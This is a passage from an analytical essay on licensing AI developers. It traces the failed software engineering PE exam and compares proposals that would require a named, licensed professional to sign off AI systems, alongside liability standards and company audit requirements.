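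The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing professionals, opposed licensing, which it considered "premature" and unlikely to solve the problems of software quality and reliability, as Hadley recounts. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, both specialists in safety-critical software, also argued against it in 2002. Their main objection was that the field had no settled body of knowledge on which to base an exam. If experts did not agree on what made software safe, passing an exam could not show that someone knew how to make it safe, and a licence might give the public false confidence. Opponents also complained that the general engineering exam covered subjects, such as thermodynamics, that few software developers had studied or needed.

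Parnas wanted an exam to keep out people who lacked the basics, which requires only agreement on what the basics are. Knight and Leveson wanted evidence that the knowledge it tested would make software safer, and in 2002 that was hard to provide. Investigators could check the Hyatt Regency's connections against a building code, but software engineers had no comparable test for a large program.

The supporters got their software engineering exam anyway. Ten licensing boards requested it by letter, and the NCEES board approved its development, according to *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering* in the trade magazine C+S Engineer. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) credits the exam to NSPE, the Texas board and two arms of the IEEE, an engineering society whose members include many computing professionals. NCEES first offered the exam in 2013.

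Only 81 candidates took the software engineering PE exam over its first five sittings, about 16 a year, and only 19 registered for the sixth, in April 2018. NCEES reviews any exam that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings. In February 2018, its board decided to discontinue the exam after April 2019. Hadley gives 81 as the total for the exam's whole life, but NCEES's figure leaves out the last two sittings.

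NCEES dropped the exam because too few candidates took it, so the exam's failure doesn't show that the ACM was right about the body of knowledge. The examiners had evidently agreed on enough material to fill an exam. But people can agree on what practitioners ought to know without showing that this knowledge prevents failures, so the examiners' agreement doesn't refute Knight and Leveson either.

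Hadley suggests that the low numbers more likely resulted from limited interest in licensing outside Texas, broad exemptions even within Texas, and little enforcement. A developer at a software company could work a whole career without needing a licence. The software exam offered a licence to people whose work hardly ever needed a seal, whereas Massachusetts required a seal on gas work that licensed engineers already knew how to do.

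### What a licensing exam in AI would need

NCEES offers PE exams in 24 areas, and none of them is software or AI. The nearest is probably computer engineering. To add an exam, NCEES requires three kinds of support:

- At least one undergraduate or graduate programme must focus on the subject and have accreditation from the engineering commission of ABET, which accredits technical degrees. A computer science degree that ABET accredits through its separate computing commission would not count.
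- A national professional or technical society must agree to support the exam.
- At least ten licensing boards must write letters showing that their jurisdictions need it. The request must include evidence that existing exams do not cover the subject, an estimate of how many people would take the new one, and its effect on public safety.

If the request passes, NCEES studies what practitioners do and need to know. Question writers must be subject experts with active licences, which could be a problem for an AI exam because licensed experts are probably scarce. NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) would keep the three conditions and add another review after the study, covering the likely number of candidates, the cost and any overlap with existing exams. NCEES's experience with the software exam may explain why it would check the numbers again.

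A university could create a suitable degree, and an engineering society might well support an AI exam, as the IEEE did for software. The estimate of how many candidates would take the exam looks like the hardest condition to meet, because few AI developers will want a licence until a state requires one, and a state may hesitate to require a licence that has no exam. A legislature could avoid this problem by passing the requirement and delaying its start. When NCEES approved the software exam, it expected preparation to take two and a half to three years. An AI syllabus written three years ago would already have large gaps, so Knight and Leveson's objection seems stronger for AI than it was for software. People also still dispute whether AI engineering has adequate standards.

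A state might not need a new exam. NCEES has no exam in gas distribution, and Massachusetts required a stamp from a licensed PE. It relied on the profession's rule that engineers work only within their competence. A state could similarly require a PE's seal on an AI system that controls a water treatment plant. This would be much quicker than creating a new branch of the profession, but it would depend on engineers being honest about whether they understood the AI.

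### How far the software record applies to AI

Hadley compared nine policies for making AI more responsible and concluded that the history of software licensing does "not suggest a promising outcome for licensure of AI developers". Hadley took the case for licensing seriously, quoting the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt's remark that it is odd to license professionals who serve the public but not the people who build systems to replace those professionals' judgment. Hadley expected more from audits before an AI system is released and from accountability afterwards, though these also face the highest barriers to adoption. Hadley was open to licensing the auditors.

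Hadley's inference looks sound for a voluntary licence aimed at AI developers in general. Most of these developers work for companies, so exemptions like those that left the software exam with few candidates would probably cover them, and their employers would have little reason to ask for a licence.

The software record provides much less evidence about compulsory licensing. Texas left broad exemptions in place, so it never tested the effects of requiring developers to hold a licence to release certain software. The record also does not show whether licensed developers write safer programs.

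Hadley also mentions Mittelstadt's narrower option of licensing or certifying only the developers of higher-risk or public-sector systems, such as facial recognition for the police. This resembles the Massachusetts gas law, which applies only to work that could pose a material risk to the public. But a gas company's pipes are in one state, under a regulator that already oversees the company, while an AI company can serve customers in every state from one office. Massachusetts could also draw on engineers who already had licences, and it acted just after a disaster.

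Hadley also objects that individual developers usually have limited influence over their employers, and that failures of AI systems can rarely be traced to one person. This objection would apply even to a compulsory licence. The doctrine of responsible charge deals with this by requiring the engineer who seals the work to have had authority over it. Passing an exam does not give developers that authority, so a law that required AI developers to be licensed would also have to require employers to grant it.

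## Proposals for a named professional to approve AI systems

A licence alone doesn't give AI developers authority over what their employers release. Four proposals would give a named professional a role in releasing AI systems, but they differ a lot in how much authority that person would have.

### Four proposals

When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice on a framework for managing AI risks, NSPE recommended making one credentialed person responsible for decisions about protecting the public. This person could be a PE or a "duly certified" individual, and would have authority to approve or reject the methods and other characteristics of a specific AI project. A certified individual might not hold a licence that could be revoked.

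NSPE's *Position Statement No. 03-1774* (2023) states that people who design, develop or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same licensure standards as engineers. The current version adds people who deploy such systems, and says upgrades should meet the same standard of care as the initial launch. Neither version includes the idea of one person who can reject a project.

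Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposed in 2025 that anyone who builds commercial AI products should need a federal licence. A board of practitioners and lay members would decide what counts as AI engineering, including whether people who compile training data or test models need a licence. The profession would write detailed technical standards and discipline members who broke them, and people harmed by bad engineering could sue individual engineers for malpractice. Sharma would exempt academic research and open-source work on the grounds that they aren't meant for public consumption, although many people use open-source models.

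Sharma cites the Hyatt Regency collapse as a precedent and proposes that whoever gives final approval to an engineering decision for an AI product should answer for all the work behind it, from preparing the data to red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Engineers could also refuse instructions that breach professional standards, much as a doctor can refuse to see more patients than is safe. Sharma does not say that the final approver must have directed the work, which the engineering doctrine also requires.

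*Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) proposes the role closest to an engineer of record, a new profession with the working title of AI Architect. Legislation would require an Architect to sign off certain AI systems, while other developers could work without a licence. The Architect would be involved at each stage of development and deployment and oversee substantive changes afterwards. Professional duties would outrank duties to the employer, and firing an Architect for carrying them out could count as wrongful dismissal. An Architect who failed in these professional duties could be struck off the register.

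Architects would also carry insurance against negligence claims. NiFhaolain and colleagues found that Ireland requires such insurance for 69 of its 229 regulated professions, all in work that affects people's health, safety or rights. They suggest starting with AI systems that governments buy, which would give companies a reason to employ Architects before a wider law required it.

A9219, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), is a bill that would require a company developing AI for use in a regulated profession to show that at least one expert was "directly and substantially involved" in design, data selection and training, testing, and evaluation after release. The expert would need a licence or other credential in a regulated field and three years' experience. A doctor might fill this role for a diagnostic tool, and an engineer for a structural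 safety tool.

The company would send the state attorney general the experts' names and qualifications, the stages they worked on, and any known risks or ethical concerns disclosed during development. The attorney general would certify companies that comply. The experts would not seal the work and could not veto its release. A doctor who objected at every stage could still count as substantially involved, and the company could release the product and report the doctor's name, though the attorney general might learn of the objections. The developer would face penalties of up to $50,000 per violation, but the bill creates no new way to discipline the expert.

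Assembly Member Cunningham introduced A9219 on 3 November 2025, and the Assembly referred it to the Committee on Science and Technology. The bill's text records no later step. If the bill does not pass before the 2025–2026 session ends, a legislator will have to reintroduce it.

The table compares the proposals with the five features of responsible charge.

| Feature | NSPE | Sharma | NiFhaolain and colleagues | New York State Assembly, A9219 |
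|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence at stake | Yes for a PE, not necessarily for a certified individual | Yes, a new federal licence | Yes, a place on a professional register | No new risk to the expert's licence |
| Control throughout the work | Oversight, with no stages specified | Not required of the final approver | Involvement at every stage | Involvement at every stage, without control |
| Power to reject | Yes, in the advice to NIST | Yes, where professional standards support it | Yes, by withholding sign-off | No |
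| Personal signature | A named decision-maker, but no seal | A final approver, compared to an engineer with a seal | Yes | No, only a name in a report |
| Outside discipline | Existing boards, for PEs | New disciplinary tribunals | A regulatory body and the courts | The attorney general can penalise the developer |

An engineer in responsible charge needs to be closely involved in the work and have the power to reject it. NSPE's advice to NIST gives someone the power to reject a project but doesn't specify how closely that person must follow the work. The New York bill requires close involvement but doesn't grant the power to reject.

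### Signing off a general-purpose model

Suppose the law required a licensed engineer to sign off before a company could release a general-purpose AI model. Suppose also that the engineer worked for the company, had joined the project at the start and had the authority to stop it. These assumptions are generous, but they make it easier to distinguish problems caused by the technology from those caused by the employer.

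In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Bryan Choi describes what developers decide when they train a model. They choose the model's structure, the learning algorithm and some settings for the training process, and they collect and prepare the data. The algorithm then automatically adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model. If the developers don't like the result, they change the settings or the data and train again. They often reuse settings and datasets that other people put together.

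The engineer could control most of these decisions, and could halt a training run or reject the model it produced. This would probably satisfy North Carolina's requirement of authority over work in progress. But nobody chooses the strength of each connection in the model the way an engineer chooses the thickness of a beam. The engineer could explain why the team left out a dataset, but often couldn't explain why the model gave a particular answer. The engineer could pass Florida's similar test for the decisions that people made, but much of the model's behaviour depends on connection strengths that nobody chose.

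North Carolina also expects engineers to know the scope of the work and its limitations. This may be the hardest requirement to meet for a general-purpose model, because customers will use it in ways that nobody at the company anticipated. The Hyatt Regency's engineers, by contrast, knew that their walkways had to hold people and how many pounds per square foot to allow for.

Testing can make up for some of this. Developers can test the model on data held back from training to estimate how well it will do on new cases. Choi points out that this works only if the test data resembles real-world data. Open-ended answers are harder to score than simple classifications, and people can provoke strange behaviour by attacking a model. The engineer could still choose the tests, set the pass marks before seeing any results, and refuse to sign if the model failed.

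Each update to a model would need a new signature because, as with a digitally signed drawing, approval of one version should not carry over to the next. NiFhaolain and colleagues require oversight only of "substantive" changes, which would save a lot of paperwork, but someone would have to decide which changes are substantive. Customers may also retrain the model or connect it to other software. The engineer doesn't control that work and would have to disclaim responsibility for it, as Missouri allowed engineers to do for parts of a building.

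A large company could divide the job of approving an AI system among several engineers, as Florida allows on construction projects. One could answer for the security of the data and another for a filter that blocks dangerous requests. This works less well for the model's overall behaviour, which depends on the data, the training and the later adjustments together, so someone would still have to answer for the whole system.

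The engineer could truthfully certify that this exact version of the model went through certain training steps and tests, list the results and known failures, and state that they had the power to stop the release and judged the model acceptable for certain uses. They could not truthfully certify that the model is safe for whatever customers do with it.

Engineers don't guarantee buildings either, but they can check a design against a building code. The model's engineer would mostly certify that it had passed tests the company chose. Even a certificate this narrow could be useful. Duncan could not honestly have signed a statement saying he had calculated the strength of the walkway connections, and the managers at Columbia Gas could not honestly have signed one saying they had read every step of the plan.

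### Whether standards have to come first

Disciplining an engineer or deciding a malpractice suit requires a standard for judging the work. In most negligence suits, a jury asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it can find that a whole industry was careless. For doctors and lawyers, the standard is customary care. The jury asks only whether they departed from accepted practice in their field, and following a respectable minority school of thought is a defence.

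Sharma wants AI engineers to be held to a standard of customary care, and presents Choi as sceptical of this because the field is young and lacks agreed standards. Sharma replies that these are reasons to create a profession, since doing so would force the field to mature. Other professions also work with incomplete knowledge. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, and psychiatrists wrote a diagnostic manual by having thousands of experts review research and test proposals over six years.

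Choi finds little agreement on what AI developers owe the public, but that would support applying the customary care rule to them, since the rule exists for fields where experts disagree. Choi doubts the rule fits partly because AI development may become too uniform to need it. Developers use similar methods and can measure errors more easily than conventional programmers can, so experts might agree on enough for ordinary negligence law to work. Choi also thought that AI was not yet an essential service, a claim that was more convincing in 2024 than it is now.

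For the near term, Choi therefore preferred strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. That September, Choi (2024) wrote in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that customary care was "arguably" a better fit because practices were still changing quickly.

Sharma and Choi disagree more clearly about licensing. Sharma says that courts will refuse to apply customary care to AI engineers unless licensing is mandatory. Choi considers a licence neither necessary nor sufficient, and notes that courts have often held architects and engineers to ordinary reasonable care instead. This weakens Sharma's argument that customary care would protect AI engineers from unfair lawsuits, because engineers have largely lost that protection despite having licences and seals.

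Sharma's reply about standards is partly right. A new profession could quickly prohibit practices that nearly everyone considers bad. Sharma describes hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out during the Covid-19 pandemic. Reviewers found them unfit for patients because of basic errors in training or testing. A board could discipline an engineer for errors like those today.

It is much less clear that a profession could settle how to measure the safety of a general-purpose model. Choi quotes NIST acknowledging a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" for AI risks. Even if experts agreed on a test, they would still face Knight and Leveson's question of whether passing it prevents harm. Sharma's history of medicine supports this doubt, since doctors improved through longer training and the new science of bacteriology as well as through licensing.

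### Capacity, blame and competition

Even with good standards, the person who signs may not be able to oversee the system. Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that laws require human oversight without ensuring that the human can provide it. People trust automated systems too readily, and their attention drifts when a system usually works. Htin cites an experiment in which people in a simulated fire followed a robot towards a blocked exit, although the robot had malfunctioned earlier and a marked exit was available. Some checks may be impossible for a human, as when a hospital buys an AI tool because it detects patterns in scans that doctors can't see.

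Much of this evidence concerns people who monitor a system while it runs. The objection is weaker for an engineer deciding on a release, who can take weeks and ask for more tests. But an engineer who has approved ten updates without trouble may well read the eleventh test report less carefully. Htin suggests making judges record their reasoning before they see a computer's risk score. A similar rule would help here, requiring the engineer to write an assessment before seeing the team's recommendation.

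NiFhaolain and colleagues expect Architects to insist on models that are transparent enough to check, which would encourage companies to build them. If companies cannot build a competitive model that is transparent enough, the Architect will have to either accept less transparency or refuse to sign.

A signer might also take the blame for things the company controls. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Htin gives the example of a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had misclassified the pedestrian. Uber reached a civil settlement with the family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme, with negligent homicide.

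An AI engineer could be in a similar position if executives set the release date and the testing budget and the engineer only signs. NiFhaolain and colleagues reply that the Architect's responsibility would not replace the company's, and that the law would protect Architects from dismissal. Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, which would give them a reason not to push engineers into bad decisions. These protections are worth having, but a company could still pass over a strict engineer for promotion or choose an agreeable one for the role.

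Under engineering law, an engineer without real authority over the work should refuse to seal it. That engineer is harder to replace because NCEES requires a successor to repeat the professional work. A licensing board can also act against the firm, as Missouri's did after the Hyatt Regency collapse. An AI law that punished only the signer would leave the company free to hire another signer.

Critics also say that licensed professions keep newcomers out and reduce supply without improving the service. Sharma concedes that some requirements are hard to defend, such as training cosmetologists for ten times as many days, on average, as emergency medical technicians, but argues that licensing is justified where customers can't judge quality themselves, as with AI. To stop the profession from serving itself, Sharma would put as many non-practising as practising engineers on the board, have a separate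 agency enforce the standards, and apply antitrust law to the board. Sharma adds that a portable licence would help engineers leave large companies and start their own.

Those measures would make it harder for engineers to run the board for their own benefit, but companies would still have to pay for licensed staff, which is easier for a large company than for a start-up. Requiring a licence only for the person who signs, as NiFhaolain and colleagues propose, should cost less than licensing everyone who builds a commercial system.

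### Auditing the company instead

Recent American measures put the duty on companies. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. A developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement starts in January 2028. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also protects employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

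As the law firms describe it, the Illinois act exposes the company to financial penalties but puts no individual's licence at risk. An auditor who is also an accountant or engineer might have to answer to a licensing board for careless work, but AI auditors have no established profession to discipline them. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, likewise complains that the law describes "a profession that does not exist". An annual audit could also come months after a release, too late to direct the work.

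The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is weaker because it is voluntary. Despite the name, it covers AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain. The original commitments had no dates. In December the companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

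- By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The companies set no deadline for the auditors. None of these commitments puts an individual's licence at risk or gives a named professional the power to stop a release.

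Audits at least cover the company that sets the budget and release date, which a single engineer may be unable to change. A state could also require a licensed person to sign each audit report, and Hadley was open to licensing auditors. That person would be more like a public accountant than an engineer of record, because an auditor has to stay independent of the work that an engineer of record has to direct.
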